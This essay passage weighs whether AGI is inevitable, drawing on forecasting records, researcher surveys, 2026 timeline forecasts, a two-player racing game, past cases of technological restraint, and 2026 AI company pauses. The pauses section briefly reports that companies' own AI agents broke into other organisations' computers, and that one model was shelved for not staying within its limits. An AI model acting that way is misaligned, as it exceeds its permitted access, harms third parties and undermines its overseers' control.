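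Forecasters of military technology seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them. A forecast counted as true if, in any technologically developed country, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling the system, or somebody was using it, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, scored 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, scored 0.65.

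Kott and Perconti's rule suits AGI better than Albright's, because AGI, like Concorde, could exist without selling well. But they both worked for the army's research laboratory, and they left out forecasts too vague to score. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, so if a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress, they scored the claim that it would be.

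The same kind of forecast can score much worse under a stricter rule. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. To succeed, a forecast had to miss the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast for twenty years ahead therefore failed if the technology arrived in thirteen years or in twenty-seven.

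Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who thought seriously about the future but weren't famous for having been right about it. He asked Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Contractors marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov was right on 44% of predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. Asimov did much better on what technology would be able to do, getting 11 of 15 right. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually had to assume one.

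| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Computing or information technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | 100 | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight judges | 45% | About 80% |
| Military technology, for 2020 | 81 | Tested prototype, sale or trial use, with partial credit | 76% | 87% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, 30 or more years ahead | 389 | Marked correct, with ambiguous cases left out | 44% | Not separated (51% for all technology) |

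Karnofsky concludes that past futurists were overconfident but not clueless, and that people should therefore take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. That is reasonable, since even a 50% chance of a world-changing event deserves attention. But his conclusion doesn't support the claim that AGI is inevitable, because a forecaster who is right half the time can't show that something is certain to happen.

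Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher conclusion in 2022. Luu graded the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list who had made clear enough predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. The forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* presents these results as a case against Karnofsky and Arb. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better, but Luu chose them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

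Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. A widely repeated article put his accuracy at 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the list the article cited and got 7%. Karnofsky mentions two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of the predictions for 2009 were rated true, while for 2019 false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

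Luu blames Kurzweil's failed predictions on his habit of extending exponential curves without asking what drives them. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that machines will reach human level by 2029. Many AI researchers now find that date plausible, so he may turn out to be nearly right about AGI despite his bad record.

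### Which past cases resemble AGI?

To estimate the odds of AGI from these rates, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to show how often such things happen. AGI fits many reference classes, and the estimate depends on which one the forecaster chooses.

Kahn and Wiener's list suggests about a 45% chance of AGI by the expected date if AGI is classed with technologies that experts thought possible, and 80% if it is classed with computing technologies. Nobody seems to have scored a full list of technologies with very large funding, and the famous examples are mixed. The Manhattan Project and Apollo reached their goals within a few years, but the "war on cancer" that President Nixon began in 1971 has not cured cancer. Technologies that already partly work probably do better than most. The laser-guided tank shell, one of Kott and Perconti's examples,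 extended a method that American bombs had used since the Vietnam War.

Fusion power belongs to several of these sets too. Physicists have long known that it is possible, governments have spent billions on it, and it partly works. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target it had hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers used far more electricity than the fusion released. But no fusion plant supplies a grid yet, although the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would control fusion energy within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

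People remember these misses because of the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. Hardly anyone remembers that Kahn and Wiener were right about satellite television, or that they expected people to hibernate for months. People also forget technologies that did better than forecast. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites computers and mobile phones, whose success sometimes surprised even their inventors. A list like Albright's avoids the cherry-picking that a commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* warns against, but someone still has to decide whether AGI belongs on it.

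The most obvious reference class is earlier forecasts of AGI, and their record is bad. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was wrong, and so was everyone else whose predicted date has passed, unless AGI is already here. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because until AGI first arrives, every forecast that comes due must fail, and the record would look just as bad whether AGI arrives next year or never.

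A narrower reference class resembles AGI more closely but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only AGI, so no single rate is correct. Forecasters can at best start from several rates and adjust them for what is known about AI. The scored lists suggest starting at roughly 50% to 80% for a dated forecast in computing. They provide little evidence about whether the technologies that missed their dates will arrive later, since Albright's judges could mark a forecast "not yet".

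### What AI researchers expect

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and others at specialist conferences when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They published the 170 replies in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The survey let people answer "never". Only 4.1% said that the chance of AGI would never reach 50%, but 16.5% said that it would never reach 90%. The survey told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and even so, this larger group thought that AGI would never become nearly certain, which is different from predicting that it would never come. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which made AGI look more certain than their respondents thought it was.

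AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, a higher standard than AGI. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060.

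Survey respondents also estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. Such a machine should be able to do every job, so these answers depend too much on the question's wording to be precise estimates.

These researchers also answered on the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, so the survey gives no evidence about whether research will continue or, arguably, whether anyone will stop it. If there were a 20% chance that a war, collapse or ban would end the research before 2047, the 50% estimate would fall to about 40%.

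AI researchers may also know little more about the future of AI than other informed people do. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions about technology with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts in a technology predicted it no better than anyone else.

### The odds implied by a 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

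The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The experts' two figures imply these chances.

| When AGI arrives | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| By 2050 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| After 2050 but before 2100 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| In 2100 or later, or never | 1 − 0.80 = 20% |

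By the panel's figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is slightly under 50%. Someone who reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" misstates those odds and leaves out the chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, because experts who give high answers to one question may give low answers to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 10%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 9.5%, 40% and 27%, and the median of those is 27%.

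The panel's figures fit the simplest version of the hazard model, in which AGI has a constant chance of about 2.2% a year of arriving. That rate gives roughly 41% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, with even odds around 2058. If it continued after 2100 and nothing foreclosed AGI, AGI would almost certainly arrive eventually. But the figures fit equally well with the view that AGI will come this century or never. A panellist who believes AGI is eventually inevitable and one who gives it a 20% chance of never arriving could both have given 80% as the chance of AGI by 2100.

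The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. On one benchmark, the experts' forecast for 2026 was 14%, when AI had already reached 33%. This is a good reason to move their dates for AGI earlier but a weaker reason to raise the 80%, because an expert who doubts that AGI will arrive this century may be thinking of wars, bans or a ceiling on AI progress, and faster benchmark progress doesn't make a war less likely.

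### Forecasts of AGI within a few years

Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, had a combined median forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The test for that system includes assembling a model car, so it is stricter than AGI in one respect. The forecasters' median for a "weakly general" system was August 2028.

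The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", gives even earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would go well beyond AGI. By contrast, a steady 2.2% chance of AGI each year gives less than a 4% chance that it will arrive between the spring of 2026 and the end of 2027.

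They changed their dates mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. For the new forecasts, they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

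When a model gives something a 4% chance and a report says it has happened, the report could also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4%, and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should give the speed-up a probability of:

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

These error rates are invented, and a forecaster who already distrusted the model would start higher than 4%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should have started higher, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An earlier Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, doubled its writer's estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the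 end of 2028 to just under 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

The agreement between the AI Futures Project's methods is also less impressive than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI contradict such forecasts. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than "AI 2027" had predicted. If he is right, the extrapolations start from tasks that are unusually easy for AI.

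The group deserves credit for checking its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Nine months after the first grading, they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and estimates that change this much in a few months could easily change back.

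People outside the group who also expect AGI early have done fairly well at short-term forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey whose participants gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. This record makes them more credible about next year's benchmark scores than the experts who guessed too low, but nobody can yet check whether they are also better at predicting AGI.

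Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months, and don't consider them inevitable. Lifland and colleagues don't consider them inevitable either. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the 35–65% doesn't account for the chance of a slowdown. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

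## Whether competition makes AGI unavoidable

The forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some developers say they would like to slow down, but many people think the assumption is safe because a developer who stopped would only let a rival build AGI first. Vinge made this argument in 1993, and companies and governments have repeated it since. If the argument is right, competition will prevent any lasting halt to AGI development.

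The argument that competition makes AGI unavoidable works only if several parties can build AGI, so that one party's refusal wouldn't prevent it. Each must also do better by building it than by holding back.

### Simultaneous invention

Inventions rarely depend on one person. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In examples of theirs that Kelly (2010) quotes in *What Technology Wants*, five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to an essay quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the sociologist Robert Merton counted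 261 multiple discoveries in 1961 and noticed that people had been independently describing the phenomenon itself since the early nineteenth century.

This is good evidence that AGI doesn't depend on Sam Altman or any other individual, but much weaker evidence that somebody must build it. A list of inventions that several people made independently leaves out any machine that was possible but never built. It also doesn't show how common independent invention is, because that would require counting the inventions that only one person made. Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history to see whether the same things appeared.

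The preconditions also include people's interest. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. But sometimes too few people are working on it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Plenty of investigators are working on AGI now, but a ban would aim to stop them.

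Even if competition guarantees that people keep trying to build AGI, they may still fail because they lack the necessary knowledge. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the programme a universally acknowledged failure.

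### How rivalry selects technologies

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how competition might override people's choices, through a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies can choose among technologies, but some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that choose others lose territory, trade or influence, or copy their rivals to avoid losing them. Eventually, most of the remaining societies use the stronger technologies, whatever their people originally wanted. Dafoe thinks choice can matter a great deal on a small scale even if competition determines the broad direction.

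Japan's history with guns illustrates how a country can restrain a technology for a long time and how competition can end that restraint. In the sixteenth century, Japanese armies used firearms in huge numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they restricted gunmaking and most foreign contact, and Japanese guns hardly improved for two centuries. This was possible while Japan had no serious military rival. In 1853, American warships arrived with far better guns and demanded that Japan open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

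Dafoe's mechanism favours technologies that strengthen whoever has them, and AGI may not do that if its makers can't control it. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy the world when used would be worthless to its creators, so no deep economic force would pull people to build it, although they might build it by mistake. Selection normally corrects such mistakes because others see what went wrong and avoid it, but it can't if the first mistake kills everyone. The mechanism therefore makes AGI likely only if AGI is useful to its builders or they wrongly believe it will be.

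The economist Noah Smith offered a newer version of the competition argument in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. It concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that it soon becomes far more capable than people. Smith argues that if some level of ability would trigger an intelligence explosion, AI will reach that level. He says halving the pace of progress would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He believes sufficiently frightened societies could slow AI down, but he does not believe they could halt it completely.

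Smith's arithmetic is right, but the delay depends on the size of the slowdown. If progress ran at a tenth of its present speed, an event due in five years would take fifty. That is long enough for new governments, new treaties or a disaster to change the outcome. Smith gives no separate reason why a halt is impossible. He quotes Vinge's claim that competition makes bans useless, but if that were entirely true, a slowdown would be impossible too, since a country that slows down also gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. A halt is in one respect easier to enforce than a slowdown, because any large training run would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge whether it was too large.

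### A game with two builders

Suppose two rival companies or countries must each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains an advantage. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. So both build and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that competition makes AGI inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

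The game changes if AGI might cause a catastrophe that hurts both sides. Suppose the catastrophe would lower each side's payoff by 10 and has probability p if at least one side builds AGI. Then if either side builds it, both lose an average of 10 × p.

| Your choice | You get, if the other holds back | You get, if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − 10p |
| Build | 4 − 10p | 2 − 10p |

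When p is above 0.1, building alone yields less than 3, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual building is still an equilibrium too, because once your rival is building, you face the risk anyway and get 1 more by joining in.

Which of them the players end up in depends on how much they trust each other. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

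q > 1 / (10p)

Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. If the risk is 20%, a player should hold back if the other is more likely than not to do the same. If the risk is 10%, it would have to be certain that the other would hold back, and even then it would gain nothing from holding back itself. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimates a 50% chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans. At that risk, a 20% chance that the other side will hold back is enough to justify holding back.

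Setting the harm from a catastrophe at 10 makes it ten times as bad as being the only builder is good. That number is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If extinction is a hundred times as bad, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk passes 1%. A leader who considers defeat by a rival almost as bad as extinction would agree to stop only at a much higher risk.

Both sides also have to believe in the danger. Suppose one thinks p is 2% and the other thinks it is 30%. The first will build whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, does better by building too. Real disagreements are at least this wide. Common Dreams also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and thinks the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

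Inspections could partly make up for a lack of shared fear. Suppose there is a chance d that the other side catches a cheat early enough to start building as well. The cheat then gets 2 − 10p instead of 4 − 10p, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if:

2d + 10p > 1

Even with no risk of catastrophe, a chance of catching cheats (d) above 50% is enough, and a 5% risk lowers that threshold to 25%. But catching them may be hard. Korzekwa (2023) observes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that a nuclear power plant is obvious from early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could track advanced chips, since few factories make them, though this will get harder if researchers learn to do the same training with fewer chips.

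The reward for building alone may also be smaller than developers think. *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column in Mint, attributes the race partly to a belief that the first company with a self-improving AI will pull permanently ahead. The writer expects rivals to catch up within a month or two, as they have so far. If the lead is worth less than 1, the lone builder's payoff falls below 4, and a smaller risk is enough to sustain mutual restraint. But if rivals are only a month or two behind, one company stopping won't delay AGI by much.

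Some people who work on AI policy dispute that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote in the summer of 2026 that leading American companies were unprepared for runaway progress but felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. Irving disagreed because he thought the situation was so dangerous that it wasn't rational for anyone at a leading company to work on making AI more capable. He added that if one person or company stopped, others could stop more easily.

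A small change to the game shows how Irving could be right. The table assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one, but two might cut corners to beat each other. Suppose the risk is 20% if one builds and 35% if both do. If your rival builds, you get 1 − 2 = −1 by holding back and 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 by building. If your rival holds back, you get 3 by holding back and 2 by building. Holding back is now better whatever your rival does, even without a treaty. With many builders, however, each additional one adds less to the risk, so the incentive to stop alone is weaker.

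In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that both countries have a rational interest in not destroying themselves. That makes an agreement possible, but if neither country trusts the other, the same self-interest can keep both building superintelligence. They need a way to stop together, such as a treaty with inspections.

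### Technologies that people held back from

People have turned down valuable technologies before, which weakens the competition argument. Grace thinks they do so often, and that they make real choices in the face of economic forces "feebler than commonly thought." Her former colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for cases, and the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists several, with estimates of what people gave up. But AGI would probably be worth more than any of them to the first country or company that had it.

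| Technology | What people gave up | Who would have gained | Has restraint lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little of economic or military value | A few parents and clinics | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Germline editing (inherited changes to human genes) | Perhaps a lot, but decades away | Families, and possibly whole countries | One scientist broke it in 2018 |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Mostly the public | Only in some countries |
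| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Most of the world | So far |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | The country that cheated | No |

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. This restraint has held without a binding worldwide treaty. But it is a weak test of whether restraint can survive competition, because cloned babies would take as long as any others to grow up and would give a country no advantage over its rivals.

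Germline editing is a better test. A country that made its children healthier or cleverer would in theory become more competitive, yet Grace notes that hardly any country has tried, even without an explicit agreement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The taboo survived, since no country started a race to copy him, but it hadn't stopped him. If a taboo on AGI failed even once in this way, AGI would exist. The benefits of editing embryos also take a generation to arrive, while an AI company can sell a new model the week it's finished.

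Nuclear power was already working and profitable when countries turned against it. Italy banned it after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. Korzekwa says safety rules increased construction costs in the United States tenfold. Limits on building also reduced what engineers could learn. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but after about 1970 each new one tended to cost more. This suggests that restricting the sale of AI could also slow its development, though developers can make a lot of progress with models they never release.

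Borretti cites nuclear power as proof that societies will give up enormous benefits for safety, and says nuclear power is effectively illegal everywhere. That is an exaggeration, because France gets most of its electricity from reactors and China is building dozens. A country without nuclear power loses only some money, even if its neighbor has it. If AGI worked as its developers hope, a country without it might fall behind in every industry and in war.

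The largest estimate in the table is for geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. For decades climate scientists avoided even studying it. In 2006 the influential scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea, and within two years the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold. So restraint based on a taboo can weaken quickly after one respected person breaks it. Nobody has deployed the technology, partly because one country would pay for it while every other country also got the cooling.

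Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt his cases is that, although the total benefits were huge, it isn't clear that any one company or government could have kept much of them. He expects the profits from AI to be easier to keep than those from nuclear power or geoengineering. When he wrote, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion. In 2026, four companies alone planned to spend more than seven times as much. The temptation to build AI is therefore much larger than when he made the comparison.

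Korzekwa's best example of a government defying a norm in secret is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system, and the two superpowers distrusted each other too much to rely on promises.

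Yet the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, never restarted the programme. It lost very little by holding back while its rival built them, because germs are hard to aim and it had nuclear weapons anyway. So a broken treaty doesn't always start a race, but a secret AGI programme would probably be more useful to the country that ran it than a biological weapons programme.

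AGI also differs from all these precedents because preventing it means nobody can build even one. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most technologies grow with their quantity, so two nuclear plants are about twice as bad as one for anyone worried about nuclear waste. Restraint that prevents 90% of the plants is 90% successful. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is an impressive success by the usual standard, but the limits on them began after the United States had built and used the bomb.

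These cases still show that a technology's value doesn't by itself guarantee that people will pursue it at full speed. They are probably an incomplete sample, since projects that people quietly decided against leave fewer records than those that went ahead. But none of them combines a prize as large as AGI, rivals who could each keep most of it, and complete, lasting restraint.

### Pauses and politics in 2026

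Borretti thinks AGI is easier to stop than these technologies because so few companies can advance the frontier. The number of companies matters a lot. If each has a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 90% with two companies, 77% with five and 8% with fifty. The decisions aren't independent, though, since one company's halt could encourage the others to stop or tempt them to continue.

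Concentration may also be temporary. If the cost of building AGI keeps falling, hundreds of companies could later afford a project that only two can afford today. A halt that begins with two companies and their governments would then have to cover many more parties each decade.

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies and others signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi explains that they asked for the ability to slow AI later, not for a pause now. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The signatories could get everything they asked for without preventing AGI.

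Senator Bernie Sanders listed the companies' earlier, stronger promises in a letter to their leaders, also quoted by Zvi. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta had said it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that nobody could reduce, and OpenAI had said it would stop at a critical level of risk until strong safeguards were in place. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its willingness to stop depends on what its rivals do, as a player's would in the prisoner's dilemma.

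Companies did stop some of their work later in the year, after their own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of its August pauses, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) covers its September pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes Anthropic's delay.

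| Announced in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI's training and other tool-using work on its most capable models | Until it was confident of extra safeguards |
| 30 November | The main training of Anthropic's next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

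OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra therefore delayed OpenAI's releases by weeks. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay, and it continued smaller research projects in the meantime.

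These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up a release while its main rival was selling new models, and Anthropic delayed its flagship within two weeks of its stock market listing. But the companies always intended to resume, so the pauses are almost no evidence that anyone will prevent AGI. They show that a company will make a small sacrifice for safety when the danger is obvious and the pause is short.

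A pause could turn into unintended prevention if investors lost interest. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a general pause would probably cause an AI winter, because progress depends on investment momentum that would be difficult to restart. But wolajacy also says that chips improve in the long run as civilisation progresses, so restarting could get cheaper during the winter, as Bostrom's argument about neglected research suggests.

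Company leaders still reject a lasting halt. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. It would give up little by pausing if its lead survived the negotiations, but Lifland himself thinks the lead is far too short for the years of safety research he wants.

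Amodei wants legal limits because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind every company. UA.News reports that he proposed mandatory testing and a regulator that could block dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would take effect after AGI already existed.

President Trump has refused to go that far. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on what the American side calls super intelligence. A channel like this could eventually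 carry the information needed to verify a halt, but so far neither country has agreed to limit what it builds.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and Sanders has urged the new Democratic majority to act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI until the government had safety rules. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Even if the bill became law, AGI would be legal in the United States once the pause ended, unless regulators decided that any system that could match people was too close to superintelligence.

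### Can belief in inevitability make itself true?

Critics say that talk of inevitability helps bring AGI about and benefits those who engage in it. AI Now argues that it adds a "veneer of inevitability" to the idea that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It also keeps investors paying for the chips and data centres that the biggest companies depend on. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes work by the journalist Karen Hao, who has documented how this rhetoric closes off debate and protects a few corporations from accountability. Scholars had studied such beliefs long before ChatGPT. Dotson (2015) examines how social life leads citizens to see some technologies as unavoidable, and notes that other scholars had already recognised the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism.

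The two-player game shows when the charge is correct. If p is below 0.1, each side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, so talk of inevitability changes nothing. If p is above 0.1, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that would gladly join a halt will build if it is convinced its rival can't be stopped, and its rival will see it building and do the same. The belief is then strictly self-fulfilling. So people who think AGI is very dangerous harm their own cause most when they call it inevitable.

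This can happen even if the belief about the rival is false. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but the Americans kept going and used the bomb against Japan.

Something similar may be happening inside AI companies. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She said some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, has called for rethinking inevitability, but Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian's complaint that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

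The belief's usefulness to AI companies doesn't show that it is false. Executives have an obvious interest in it, so listeners should discount their word, but Smith and Vinge, who had no data centres to finance, reached the same conclusion. The belief can attract money and discourage legislators, but it can't make a research method reach human level, as the billion dollars spent on Strategic Computing showed.

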